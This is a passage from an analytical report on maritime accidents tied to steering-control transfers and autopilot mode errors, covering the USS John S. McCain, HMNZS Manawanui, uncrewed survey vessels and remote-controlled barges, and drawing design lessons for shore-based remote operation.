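The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate had come on temporary assignment about three months earlier from the cruiser Antietam, which had a different steering system. The captain signed the boatswain's mate's qualification card on the day the mate arrived, before the mate had used the destroyer's bridge equipment at sea. The helmsman had joined the Navy only in February 2017 and had qualified seven weeks before the collision. The officer of the deck had been qualified for three weeks.

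More practice under the existing system might not have helped much, because the tasks sailors had to perform to qualify on this ship did not include transferring steering or engine control between stations. The senior officer responsible for the training standards did not understand the procedure for transferring steering. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), nobody on the bridge team was properly trained to use the console during a steering emergency.

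The crew could not have looked up the correct steps either. According to Soule, the NTSB found that the Navy's operating sequences had no steps for moving engine control between bridge stations or for coupling the throttles, and no warning that some actions uncoupled them. It also found that the ship's own written procedures did not explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another.

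The 14 people on the bridge were also tired. They had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24 hours, and some had much less. The NTSB found that they were acutely fatigued, especially the lee helmsman, and that this affected their awareness and response. Fatigue makes a slip at the screen more likely, but it cannot explain why the officer responsible for training standards did not know how a transfer of control worked.

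### Conduct or design?

The Navy found that the crew lost situational awareness after making mistakes with the steering and engine controls, did not follow the collision regulations, and did not know enough about the controls. Its report calls a commanding officer's responsibility "absolute" and attributes many of the decisions to the captain's poor judgement, but adds that no single person bears full responsibility. A summary published in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017) blamed "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance".

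Much of the Navy's case against the captain concerns staffing. The Navy uses a larger team with specialised qualifications for entering port. The navigator, the operations officer and the executive officer all recommended calling this team earlier, but the captain scheduled it for 06:00, 40 minutes after the ship would enter the busy channel. If he had followed their advice, an expert helmsman and a qualified engineer at the lee helm would have been on duty. The Navy thinks a collision would then have been unlikely, which seems right, since both would have known the console better.

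The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the team's loss of awareness, its failure to follow the emergency procedure, and the use of backup manual mode as contributing factors. It also found that the design of the touch-screen system "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

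The Navy's report also mentions the design, but in a section headed "Training". It describes how any station could take control and presents this as a fact sailors should have known, without discussing whether the system should work that way.

Some press coverage overstated the role of the touch screens. Riviera's headline was *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, but the NTSB did not include the touch screens in its statement of probable cause. A feature in gCaptain strongly criticizes the system but acknowledges that it had run for years without a major incident, which suggests that trained crews could use it.

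The crew can fairly be faulted for poor procedural compliance over the radio call and the override button, because they had written instructions to use both. That criticism does not apply to the transfer itself, for which no procedure had been written. The Navy gave too little weight to the design. Better training would have to reach every new sailor on every such ship, whereas a screen that prompted the helmsman to confirm the loss of steering would have stopped this transfer regardless of what the crew knew.

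### What the Navy changed

The Navy's first changes dealt mostly with crews and traffic rather than the console itself. It ordered its ships to broadcast their identity and position, particularly in heavy traffic. It also planned larger crews, a bridge teamwork course and watch schedules that follow the body's daily rhythm. To improve awareness of traffic, it intended to bring back manual tracking of any vessel likely to pass within 5,000 yards.

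The NTSB also recommended that destroyers with this system stay in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, as Naval Technology reported, and that the Navy follow an established standard for designing marine equipment around its users. It noted that an operator can see or feel whether two mechanical throttle levers are together. Others on the bridge can see this too, which is harder with sliding bars on one person's screen. The Navy planned to start replacing the touch-screen throttles with mechanical controls in the summer of 2020, according to Professional Mariner.

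Crews on other naval ships have also been confused about steering control. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes four such incidents, none of which involved a failure of the steering equipment. In one, a ship leaving a pier did not respond to the wheel because its crew had left control in aft steering after tests the day before. When the alarm sounded, the sailor in aft steering operated the switches to take control, not realising that this gave it back to the bridge. The crew took up to 20 minutes to work out what had happened, while tugs held the ship in place.

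### Lessons for handovers between ship and shore

The helmsman and the lee helmsman sat side by side, and either could have leaned over to look at the other's screen. Operators in different centres, or a crew on board and an operator ashore, cannot see each other's screens this way, so they depend on their own displays and on what they tell each other. In another Navy incident, a sailor mistook a ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control in aft steering while the ship was sailing close alongside another vessel. The crew corrected this within a minute of discovering the problem because the chief engineer contacted aft steering and found out what had happened.

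It also has to be clear which station controls each function. On the McCain, control of steering, the port shaft and the starboard shaft moved between stations at three different times, and for 77 seconds the two shafts were controlled from different stations. The MASS Code's rule that only one location can have control at a time would not have prevented the confusion over steering, because steering was always controlled from a single station. A remotely operated ship may have several thrusters as well as a rudder, and a single light marked "shore in control" would not show that one thruster was still controlled from the bridge.

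The two most harmful transfers also changed the rudder order. The first changed it from a few degrees right to zero, and the last changed it to 33 degrees left. Engineers can prevent this by having the new station start from the order already in force, or by blocking the transfer until the two stations' orders match. Without such a safeguard, a shore operator who takes over with a centred joystick could cancel a turn the crew had just begun.

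If the data link fails or a shore operator collapses, another station must be able to take control without waiting for consent. But on the John S. McCain, aft steering used the same ability to take the rudder from the helm 11 seconds after the helmsman had regained it. A reasonable compromise would require both stations to agree to a planned handover and allow one-sided takeovers only in emergencies, with an alarm at the station losing control that identifies the one taking it. These rules would have to apply in every mode. Otherwise operators may routinely use the mode without the safeguard because it seems simpler or more direct, as the destroyer captains did.

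The NTSB also found that reconfiguring critical controls so close to other ships increased the risk of an accident. A shore centre can usually schedule handovers for open water, where a minute of confusion is unlikely to cause an accident.

Naval Safety Command counts more than 20 different control consoles in the US fleet and warns that they can differ even between ships of the same class, so operators who move between ships need particular care. Assigning an operator only sister ships, as Jung and colleagues advise, therefore helps only if those ships have the same controls. A company could test its operators in a simulator by having an instructor move steering control to another station without warning and measuring how long the operator takes to find it.

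## The HMNZS Manawanui grounding of 2024: an autopilot left on

The New Zealand naval survey ship Manawanui ran onto a reef off Upolu, Samoa, at 18:17:59 on 5 October 2024. The autopilot was steering and both main thrusters were working, but the ship's officers believed they had lost control of the thrusters. All 75 people on board survived, but the ship caught fire and sank the next morning. The ship and the clean-up cost about NZ$120 million, according to PINA's *Commander Yvonne Gray and two other Navy officers charged over sinking* (2026).

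The Chief of Navy set up a Court of Inquiry, which heard 64 witnesses and reconstructed events from the ship's voyage data recorder. The New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF) released interim findings in November 2024 and the full report, *Court of Inquiry*, in April 2025.

### From a routine turn to the reef

Manawanui had two azimuth thrusters at the stern, propeller units that rotate under the hull to steer the ship as well as drive it. When the ship was "in hand", or under manual control, both thrusters followed the bridge controls. In autopilot, the port thruster stayed in line with the ship while the starboard thruster turned to hold the course.

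The ship was mapping uncharted water south of Sinalei Reef in lanes that ran east and west, and it switched often between hand steering and autopilot. It turned under hand steering at 18:04, was in autopilot by 18:06, was back in hand steering by 18:11 and returned to autopilot at about 18:13. By then it was partway through a U-turn to starboard. It had been heading west and now pointed at 340 degrees, slightly west of north, with the reef ahead. The officer of the watch meant to continue turning to the east.

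| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship goes into autopilot |
| 18:13:36 | The officer of the watch and the supervisor discuss machinery breakdown drills |
| 18:14:47 | The officer orders the thrusters to turn the ship to starboard, but they do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | The electronic chart sounds an alarm, and nobody comments on it |
| 18:15:29 to 18:15:53 | The officer orders a larger angle and raises the power from 40 to about 75 per cent |
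| 18:15:57 | The officer tells the supervisor that there is "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders both thrusters astern at 80 per cent power |
| 18:16:55 | The supervisor calls the commanding officer to the bridge |
| 18:17:03 | The officer calls for an emergency shutdown |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer arrives |
| 18:17:59 | The ship strikes the reef at 10.7 knots |
| 18:18:23 | The officer reports that he has shut down the engines |
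| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and regains control of the thrusters |

The officer's first order to turn failed 3 minutes and 12 seconds before the grounding, so he had about as much time as the McCain's crew. He spent 70 seconds ordering more angle and more power before he told the supervisor that anything was wrong.

After the first impact, the ship scraped along the reef for 365 metres. NZDF's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) put this distance at 635 metres, but the positions in the final report are about 300 metres apart, which fits the lower figure better.

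The Court listed the ship's heading towards land as the first direct cause of the grounding. A turn to port would have pointed the ship out to sea, where losing control would have been much less dangerous.

### The right order in the wrong mode

A mode error happens when a person acts on a wrong belief about which mode the automation is in. The action would work in the mode they have in mind, but it has a different effect, or none, in the actual mode. The European risk method covers this result with its guideword "not followed or rejected". Turning the thruster controls was the right way to steer the Manawanui manually, but in autopilot the officer would have had to enter a new heading. That would probably have worked, because the ship had changed course in autopilot at 17:46.

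The autopilot kept control of the thrusters' direction but apparently not of their power. To go full astern, such a ship has to turn its thrusters round and then increase their power. The officer's orders increased the power, but the thrusters never turned round, so the ship sped up forwards. Its speed rose from about six knots to 10.7, and it hit the reef with roughly three times the energy it would have had at six.

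The attempt to stop also left the crew less time. If the speed rose evenly, the ship covered about 770 metres in the last three minutes. At a steady six knots, the same distance would have taken about 70 seconds longer.

### Why the crew suspected the thrusters

A thruster failure was a reasonable first guess, because a thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand a week earlier. The officer and the supervisor had also been talking about machinery breakdowns about a minute before the first order failed. The officer told the Court that a question from the supervisor had distracted him. The Court thought the question should not have distracted him, but added that the supervisor could have chosen a better time to ask it than when the ship was so close to danger. The conversation may have both made the officer forget the autopilot and led him to think of a breakdown.

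The Court inferred the true mode from the recorded thruster angles, which showed the port thruster fixed in line with the ship while the starboard one made small corrections. The steady heading was further evidence, because the wind was blowing at 20 to 25 knots from behind and to starboard, and would probably have pushed the ship off course if nothing had been steering it. It was also unlikely that both thrusters would fail at the same moment and in the same way.

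The officer mainly noticed that the thrusters were not at the angle he had ordered. Either a broken control system or an engaged autopilot would cause this, so he could not have worked out which it was by watching the angle more closely.

### A check that did not depend on the diagnosis

The navy had a written procedure for a thruster failure. NZDF's *Manawanui Bridge Check Off Cards* (2025) reproduces it from the navy's navigation manual, because the ship's own cards are not available. After the announcement to the crew, the first action on the card is "take ship in hand, test control of thruster". If that does not restore control, the officer should take all thrust off the affected thruster, stop it if necessary and, as a last resort, press its emergency stop. If both thrusters are affected, the officer should stop the ship.

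Like the override button on the McCain, the first step would have restored control even though the crew had misdiagnosed the problem. The second step would also have helped, because the power was carrying the ship towards the reef. Instead, the officer kept adding power for more than a minute after he reported the loss of steering.

The Court found that the crew did not follow the card for thruster failures. They did not announce a machinery breakdown until 50 seconds after the grounding, and then almost nine minutes passed before anyone took the ship out of autopilot.

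### Would more time have helped?

The minutes after the grounding are the best evidence on this point. More people had come to the bridge, and the ship was no longer approaching anything. The crew tried the backup controls and sent people to the thruster room, where they found no damage. At 18:27:34 somebody asked about taking the ship "out of auto", and the thrusters were responding within half a minute.

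The crew took 12 minutes and 53 seconds from the first failed order to find the fault. At six knots, a ship covers 1.3 nautical miles in that time, and the Manawanui had about half a mile. The crew would probably have found the fault sooner in open water, because after the grounding they were also searching for leaks, dropping anchors and preparing boats. Still, if they had had a few more minutes before the grounding, they would probably have spent them trying to overcome a failure that had not happened.

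The shutdown also made the diagnosis harder. Before it, either a fault or the autopilot could explain why the thrusters were not responding. Afterwards, the crew could also attribute the problem to the shutdown. The people who came to help started from the first diagnosis too. The officer told the commanding officer that he had full astern on and the ship was not stopping. His controls were set to full astern, but the thrusters were pushing the ship ahead.

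Rødseth and Wennersberg's inequality uses a single number for the time an operator needs to take control. For this crew, that time was a few seconds if they started with the card and almost 13 minutes if they did not. A designer who allowed three minutes for a takeover would have given them more than enough time with the card but far too little without it.

### Qualifications, planning and supervision

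The navy requires officers in key positions to hold a "platform endorsement", which certifies that they understand a particular ship's systems, procedures and handling. Neither the commanding officer nor the supervisor had the endorsement they needed. The supervisor had also not finished the thruster courses, and the Court considered this person unable to supervise the officer effectively. The officer of the watch had an endorsement, but the Court found that he was not eligible for it because he had not completed the required training.

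These gaps probably contributed, as the Court concluded, but they do not explain everything. The officer knew how to take the ship out of autopilot, because it had been under manual control in his charge only three minutes before the first failed order. He seems to have forgotten which mode it was in, which experienced people also do. One of the officers who came to the bridge with the commanding officer had the thruster training and an endorsement, and the officer who took over the thruster controls after the grounding was also endorsed. The bridge team still did not find the problem until 18:27.

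The crew lacked a practised habit of checking the mode first. They had planned an hour of machinery breakdown drills for that morning but did not hold them because the ship was too close to the reef, where it then continued surveying.

The ship had so little room because the survey was poorly planned. The senior surveyor was doing that job for the first time and was not qualified to plan the survey. The survey team had weeks of notice but produced no written plan, and the chapter on military survey procedures in the navy's manual was empty. Nobody had loaded a navigation plan for the task into the electronic chart. The Court also found no evidence that the navy had ever cleared the ship for survey work. With a proper plan, the ship might have turned further from the reef or out to sea, and leaving the autopilot on would then have caused only a short delay.

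The Court chose not to look for a single root cause because it feared that this would narrow its attention to one or two problems. It listed 12 contributing factors, including haste, poor supervision and staff shortages, and found that neither fatigue nor the ship's condition had contributed to the grounding. In NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the Chief of Navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, also pointed to the differences between the fleet's ships, which force sailors to learn new procedures every time they move to another ship.

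Lack of time explains the least of the three conditions. The crew had enough time to check the autopilot, though not enough to recover from a wrong diagnosis. Poor information explains more, because the officer had no clear indication of why his orders were failing. Lack of procedural knowledge explains why the error lasted but not how it began. The original lapse, leaving the autopilot on, belongs with the distractions that the European method treats as performance shaping factors.

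### Charges against three officers

The Court could not make findings of guilt. The Chief of Navy accepted all its recommendations in April 2025, according to NZDF's *Assembling Authority Comments* (2026). Three officers were charged under military law in March 2026.

PINA reports that the officer of the watch is charged with negligently causing the loss of the ship by turning towards a reef half a mile ahead and not disengaging the autopilot in time. Prosecutors accuse the supervisor of failing to supervise him properly. They accuse the commanding officer of being away from the bridge when the ship was within a nautical mile of a known reef and, separately, of failing to ensure there was an adequate plan for the survey's risks. Her lawyer indicated that she would defend the charges. None of the three had entered a plea at that point, and NZDF's *Charges laid in relation to the loss of HMNZS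 Manawanui* (2026) gave no trial date.

### What the controls could have shown

The Court's recommendations cover training, risk management, procedures, survey work and lifesaving equipment, among other things, but not the design of the bridge controls. NZDF noted in 2024 that the Court had found no problem with the performance of the thruster controls. That does not mean they were well designed. The officer had no idea why his orders were failing, even though the controls worked as their makers intended.

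The autopilot had its own button on the bridge, shown in a photograph in Boating NZ's *The timeline of a crisis* (2024). But a button or light that shows the mode helps only if someone thinks to look at it. A better design would respond to the conflict between the autopilot and manual steering. From 18:14:47 the ship's systems had data showing that the autopilot was on and that somebody was trying to steer by hand. Software could have combined these facts into a message such as "autopilot on: manual steering order not followed".

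The message would have to appear at the thruster controls, where the officer was looking. The chart alarm first sounded 2 minutes and 39 seconds before the grounding, and nobody on the bridge remarked on it. They might not have remarked on another general alarm either.

Another option is for the autopilot to disengage when somebody moves the controls firmly, as cruise control does when a driver brakes. This would have saved the Manawanui, but an accidental knock could leave a ship with nobody steering. A loud signal when the autopilot disengages would reduce that risk. Designers could also hold back extra power until the thrusters have turned to the ordered angle, so that an order for full astern could not produce full thrust ahead.

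The MASS Code's rules only partly cover this case. The Code calls for feedback on operators' orders, which would support a message of this kind. It also says operators should know where control is being exercised, but this would not have helped, because a location indicator would have correctly shown that control was on the bridge throughout.

When a remote operator's orders have no effect, another possible explanation is that the data link has failed or is delayed. An operator who suspects this may wait for the link to recover or send the same order again. If the ship is in autopilot and its controls work as the Manawanui's did, each repeated order for more power astern would drive it ahead faster.

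## Accidents with uncrewed and remotely operated vessels

Investigators could question the officers who had been on the bridge of the Royal Majesty, the John S. McCain and the Manawanui. Much less is public about accidents in which nobody on board had control. The best documented of these is a collision on Lake Erie in 2024. The most widely reported happened during US Navy tests, but little of the available information about them is official.

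### Drone boats off California

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to show its leading autonomous boats. One of them stalled. Reuters reporter Jeans wrote that officials were trying to fix a software fault when a second boat hit the stalled one on its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. DroneXL's *US Navy Drone Boat Program Faces Crashes* (2025) identifies the moving boat as BlackSea's. A video of the collision shows it approaching at high speed while the other boat drifts, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

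A few weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, a support boat was towing another BlackSea craft when the craft suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers got the captain out, who, according to DroneXL, declined medical treatment.

Only the stall has a specific published explanation, the software fault. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) summarises the Reuters findings on the Navy's trials as a whole as software problems, communication failures and human error, without saying which applied to which accident. The communication failures may have been between computers, since gmt8press' *The US unmanned naval vessel team capsized during training* (2025) mentions interruptions between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That article is a poor source, however, because it says that the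 support boat accelerated, when it was the craft in tow that did.

"Human error" could mean that an operator sent a wrong command, that a technician loaded the wrong settings, or that a test director let the second boat run while the first lay in its path. Under the European risk method, only the wrong command would count as an operator failure.

Reuters relied on videos and on a dozen people familiar with the programme. No official investigation of either accident appears to be public, so it is unknown who was supervising the second boat, what that person could see and whether they tried to stop it. The boat may have failed to detect the obstacle, or somebody may have been steering it by hand. In the towing accident, disconnecting the craft's propulsion before the tow would have been an obvious safeguard, but the Navy's towing procedure is not public either.

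### Lake Erie, August 2024

At about 19:12 on 10 August 2024, a 45-foot (14-metre) motor yacht ran over an uncrewed research craft about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The craft, a SeaTrac SP-48, was less than five metres long and shaped like a surfboard. A laboratory of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency, was using it to collect water samples. The impact threw the yacht's driver to the deck, causing minor injuries, and left the craft jammed in one of the yacht's propellers. The craft, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

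The NTSB published its findings in October 2026. A remote pilot working from home was in charge of the craft. Its navigation cameras and video recording were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). The craft was in "adapted hold" mode, in which it returned to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a radius of 150 feet (46 metres). Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that the software could not assess or avoid nearby traffic.

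So neither the pilot nor the software was looking out for other boats. The NTSB called the pilot's monitoring passive and found it insufficient for an area that pleasure boats often use.

The SP-48 could detect its own drift but not an approaching yacht, so it could not have alerted the pilot to the yacht. It therefore did not meet Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition for passive supervision, and somebody had to watch continuously, no matter how quickly the pilot could have taken over. An analyst using the European method would probably have found this gap before launch, when trying to name a performing agent for the lookout.

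The yacht was doing about 20 knots, or a nautical mile every three minutes, so a pilot who saw it half a mile away would have had 90 seconds to react. The cameras may not have given that much warning. The waves were about three feet high and the hull rose only one foot above the water, so the waves would at times have hidden the yacht from a camera mounted low down.

Even with a good picture, the pilot could only have tried to move the craft out of the way. The craft had no means of sounding a warning. Swanson (2026) notes in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* that the yacht's driver was not listening to the VHF, so a radio call would have gone unheard. At two knots, the craft would have covered about 30 metres in half a minute, enough to clear a yacht of that size if the pilot judged the yacht's course correctly.

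The driver, who had six decades of boating experience, never saw the craft. His radar mast was folded down, his chart plotter was off and he was not using the automatic identification system (AIS), which vessels use to broadcast their positions. None of this broke the rules for a boat of that size. Accounts of the findings differ on whether AIS would have helped. The Maritime Executive reports that it would have shown the craft's position, while Schuler reports that the radar and AIS equipment typical of pleasure boats in the area was unlikely to detect the craft. Both accounts agree that radar was unlikely to help, since a fibreglass hull returns only a weak echo.

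The NTSB held the craft more responsible than the yacht. It concluded that the driver could not act to avoid the craft because he could not easily perceive it, and it addressed none of its six recommendations to boaters. This seems fair, since the craft sat almost level with the waves in a busy transit area, but the driver also chose to rely entirely on his eyes by travelling at 20 knots without radar.

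The NTSB recommended that NOAA match its remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location. This implies that NOAA's procedures did not do so adequately, and the pilot may have followed them fully. The industry had no standards for how visible such craft should be or how they should avoid collisions. The Coast Guard had begun drafting two policy documents on uncrewed vessels, one in September 2020 and the other in July 2021, and Swanson quotes the NTSB as saying that neither had been published by the time of its report.

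Swanson had earlier covered a study in which a Coast Guard officer argued that uncrewed vessels do not comply at all with the rules on keeping a proper watch. The NTSB takes the narrower position that remote monitoring is acceptable in principle, provided somebody ashore does whatever the software cannot.

### The loss of the survey vessel X18

A similar collision happened in the North Sea at 12:13 on 19 September 2025. The Iceni Legend, a 22.4-metre vessel that carries technicians to wind turbines, ran into the uncrewed survey vessel X18 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe. X18 was 4.58 metres long, weighed 840 kilograms and belonged to the company XOCEAN. It sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck. The Iceni Legend took in water through its damaged bow but reached port with all six people on board unhurt.

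The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) classed the collision as a very serious marine casualty. Its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), published in September, briefly states the facts and gives no cause. It records clear skies, a low sun, light wind and a half-metre swell. The investigators considered the conditions, whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the regulation of uncrewed vessels. By then they had finished investigating and were drafting the final report.

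The interim report does not describe X18's remote operator. It leaves open whether that person was watching X18 continuously, whether and when the Iceni Legend first appeared on any screen ashore, and what the company's procedure was for an approaching vessel. No published evidence supports either blaming or clearing the operator for this collision.

CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, does name causes in *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*. The account does not identify the vessels, but the details match. The crew vessel was reportedly heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew did not see the low craft ahead. CHIRP considers the crew's loss of situational awareness the primary cause, and suggests that time pressure and familiarity with the area may have contributed. It also questions whether the crew was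 using radar and AIS properly.

CHIRP's analysis deals almost entirely with the people on the crewed vessel and does not mention the remote operator. In a very similar collision, the NTSB found fault mainly with the uncrewed craft and the way people ashore monitored it. The facts of the two collisions may justify the difference. It may also arise because a confidential report reflects what its author knew, and somebody near the crew vessel would know little about the operation ashore. When the MAIB's final report appears, it should carry more weight than CHIRP's analysis.

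### A mission that went on too long

CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes* describes an accident with a different cause. Commercial pressure kept the vessel at sea beyond its planned limits, even though the marine team had warned that the weather was getting worse. The vessel capsized on the way home, in busy navigable water, and was later recovered.

The three conditions do not explain this accident well. The marine team had the information and enough time to bring the vessel back, and apparently knew that it should. It seems to have lacked the authority to end the mission. The people watching the weather need that authority to enforce a vessel's operational envelope.

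### Barges that can be steered from shore

Inland barges are the largest vessels for which remote control has become a commercial service. Two accidents in the Low Countries at first looked like remote-control accidents. One was on 5 December 2024, when the container barge River Drone 5 collided with another vessel at Maassluis, near Rotterdam, and several containers went overboard. The Maritime Executive's *Autonomy-Equipped Barge Collides With Vessel Near Rotterdam* (2024) reports that the barge has equipment for remote steering, but that its operator said a captain on board was in command. If so, it was not an accident under remote control.

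The following year its sister vessel, River Drone 4, punctured a fuel tank in a lock on Belgium's Albert Canal and spilled fuel. The Maritime Executive's *Semi-Autonomous Barge Spills Fuel on Belgium's Albert Canal* reported that it was not yet clear whether the master on board or an operator ashore had been steering. Until that is known, the accident cannot be classified as having happened under onboard or remote control.

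According to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025), a letter to the Dutch parliament, barges in the Netherlands may sail under remote control only by exemption and with a full, qualified crew on board. The letter accompanied the first independent study of the safety of remote steering. Until then, only companies had examined it, one ship at a time.

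Schipper and Hijdra carried out that study, *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* (2025), at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. They identified 11 areas of risk, including failed transfers of control between wheelhouse and shore, poor briefing at handovers and missed traffic. They were most concerned about a total loss of the data link. They conclude that a competent person has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the barge can hold a safe position or track by itself if the link fails.

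The study predicts where failures could occur but does not count past failures. It also assumes that operators are healthy, rested and free of competing tasks. This is a reasonable way to isolate the risks of the technology, but it leaves out the effects of fatigue and distraction.

### Why so few accidents are on record

There are still few of these vessels. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026), for example, reports that the US Coast Guard used six in its 2026 trial on the Great Lakes. Most of these vessels are also small and carry nobody, so an accident that would kill people on a ship may result only in a damaged hull and an insurance claim. The Lake Erie and X18 collisions became public partly because each involved a crewed vessel. If a survey craft sinks with no other vessel nearby, its owner may be the only person who knows about it.

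Armed forces have reasons to keep their accidents quiet. The collision off California became public about a month later, after Reuters obtained videos of it.

Reporting duties also have gaps. In Belgium, the captain, owner, charterer, manager or operator of a Belgian vessel must inform FEBIMA, the federal investigator, of a maritime accident. Such duties apply only after an accident, so an operator who loses track of a ship for ten minutes without one may have nothing to report. Even after an accident, basic facts can be slow to emerge. A NOAA incident log (2024) shows that two days after the Lake Erie collision, the Coast Guard was still asking how the craft operated, what lights it carried and whether it could avoid collisions. The NTSB's findings followed 26 months later.

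A crew on board can also prevent a remote operator's mistakes from causing accidents. If an operator ashore steers a Dutch barge towards the bank and the master takes over in time, the accident figures won't include the operator's mistake.

### Why a low count says little about the failure rate

The MAIB received reports of 1,631 accidents in 2024, according to Pinsent Masons' *MAIB report flags concerns over ‘human watchkeepers’ in maritime industry*. Comparing that total with the loss of one survey vessel doesn't show that uncrewed vessels are safer, because it doesn't account for the hours each kind of vessel spent at sea.

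Even a perfect record would prove little at the present scale. Suppose that six vessels operate for seven months without an accident. Together they accumulate $T = 3.5$ vessel-years. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

This probability falls to five per cent only when $\lambda$ reaches about $3/T$, or 0.86 accidents per vessel per year. A season without accidents would therefore be compatible with a true rate of nearly one accident per vessel per year, which no shipping company would tolerate.

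Accidents are also a poor measure of operator failure. The number that becomes public is roughly

$$\text{known accidents} = \text{failures} \times \text{share causing an accident} \times \text{share made public}$$

Nobody has measured what share of failures cause accidents or what share of those accidents become public. If one failure in a hundred causes an accident and half of the accidents become public, there are 200 failures for each known accident. If one in five causes an accident and all of the accidents become public, there are five. On Lake Erie, the craft had no lookout while it held position with its cameras off, but this did harm only when a yacht happened to cross that patch of water.

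The bias can be in the opposite direction when people apply these accidents to larger ships. Large ships should have fewer collisions like the one on Lake Erie, because a yacht driver who overlooks a surfboard-sized hull is unlikely to miss a 100-metre cargo ship. However, they need far more room to turn or stop, so a remote operator who notices a danger late has less chance of avoiding it.

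## Simulator experiments with remote operators

Accidents are a slow way to learn how remote operators fail. In a simulator, researchers can repeat an encounter like the one on Lake Erie, change one condition, such as the number of ships or the time available, and record what the operator does. But no lives are at risk in a simulator, and volunteers expect something to happen.

Two sets of trials are the most directly relevant to remote operators. The European project MUNIN placed a few experienced seafarers in a mock-up of a complete shore centre and studied in detail what went wrong. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology put 32 people through short simulated emergencies and compared their performance under different conditions.

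### A shore centre with six ships per operator

The EU-funded project MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks) ran from September 2012 to August 2015 and examined whether cargo ships could cross oceans without a crew. *Human Factors in Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels* (Porathe, 2014) describes the test ship, a simulated 200-metre bulk carrier of 57,000 tonnes deadweight. An onboard computer would follow a planned route and call the operators ashore when it could not correct a problem itself, so the operators were passive supervisors.

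*From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-day trial of the shore centre. The operator had six dashboards, one per ship, plus an electronic chart, a steering display and a weather chart. Each dashboard had nine panels, and each panel had a flag that was green when nothing was wrong, yellow when something needed attention and red when the situation was critical. One person therefore had to monitor 54 flags.

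The operator could turn to a supervisor who organised help, an engineer who advised on machinery, and a captain who made the final decisions. For precise steering, the operator and captain could move to a separate room with a joystick and a projected chart.

Four master mariners and one engineer took part. They were between 28 and 49 years old and had spent an average of ten years at sea. They received about two hours of introduction and about an hour of instruction and practice on the equipment. The mariners took turns as operator and captain, and a member of the project team played the supervisor to keep the scenarios going as planned.

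| Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Engine fault 1 | A yellow flag reported a fault in an injection pump |
| Engine fault 2 | A yellow flag reported a water overflow |
| Collision avoidance | A red flag reported another ship that was not following COLREG |
| Heavy weather | A yellow flag turned red, and the software for choosing a safer route failed |
| Precise manoeuvring | The captain steered through a channel to an anchorage and handed the ship to a team that had gone on board |

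The participants said what they were thinking as they worked. The researchers filmed them, interviewed them after each scenario and searched the transcripts for recurring problems. This method can explain why an operator missed an alarm, but it does not measure how often operators miss alarms or provide effect sizes.

### Ship sense, overview and shared understanding

Seafarers call an officer's feel for how a ship is moving and how it will respond "ship sense". It comes from the view outside, the motion of the deck and experience with the ship. Participants in the trial complained that they could neither feel the waves nor hear the engines, and asked for cameras and sound from the ship, mainly to check the dashboard readings. An officer on a bridge who doubts an instrument can look out of the window, but an operator in the MUNIN centre could only look at another screen.

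Operators also had trouble keeping an overview. One missed an alarm because he was absorbed in another task. A participant said that without a sound, "we probably would miss it". After switching ships, an operator could believe he was watching one vessel while looking at another's data. The system also failed to raise some alarms, and it raised others late because the designers had set the thresholds badly.

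Alarms did not show how fast a situation was getting worse, even when the operator noticed them at once. A red flag looks the same whether the operator has twelve minutes or one. One participant said that events had moved quickly without giving any sense of urgency. Man and colleagues recommend that alarms ashore show the trend as well as the current state, and that they come earlier than on a bridge, because the person ashore starts without ship sense. For example, the display could show when a rising engine temperature will reach its limit at the present rate.

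The trial also showed that a team can lose time by sharing a problem too late. In the engine scenarios, operators soon asked for the engineer because they knew they lacked the technical knowledge. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could manage alone, and later admitted that he had called the captain late. No rule specified when he had to call. The captain, who was supposed to make the final decision, knew nothing about the situation when he was called and had to learn about it from conversation and shared screens. The commanding officer of the Manawanui was in a similar position when she reached the bridge 39 seconds before the grounding.

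A more experienced person is therefore a safeguard only if the operator calls early enough. The simplest remedy is a fixed rule, such as calling the captain for every red flag. This would waste some of the captain's time, but the operator would not have to recognise the limits of his own ability during an emergency.

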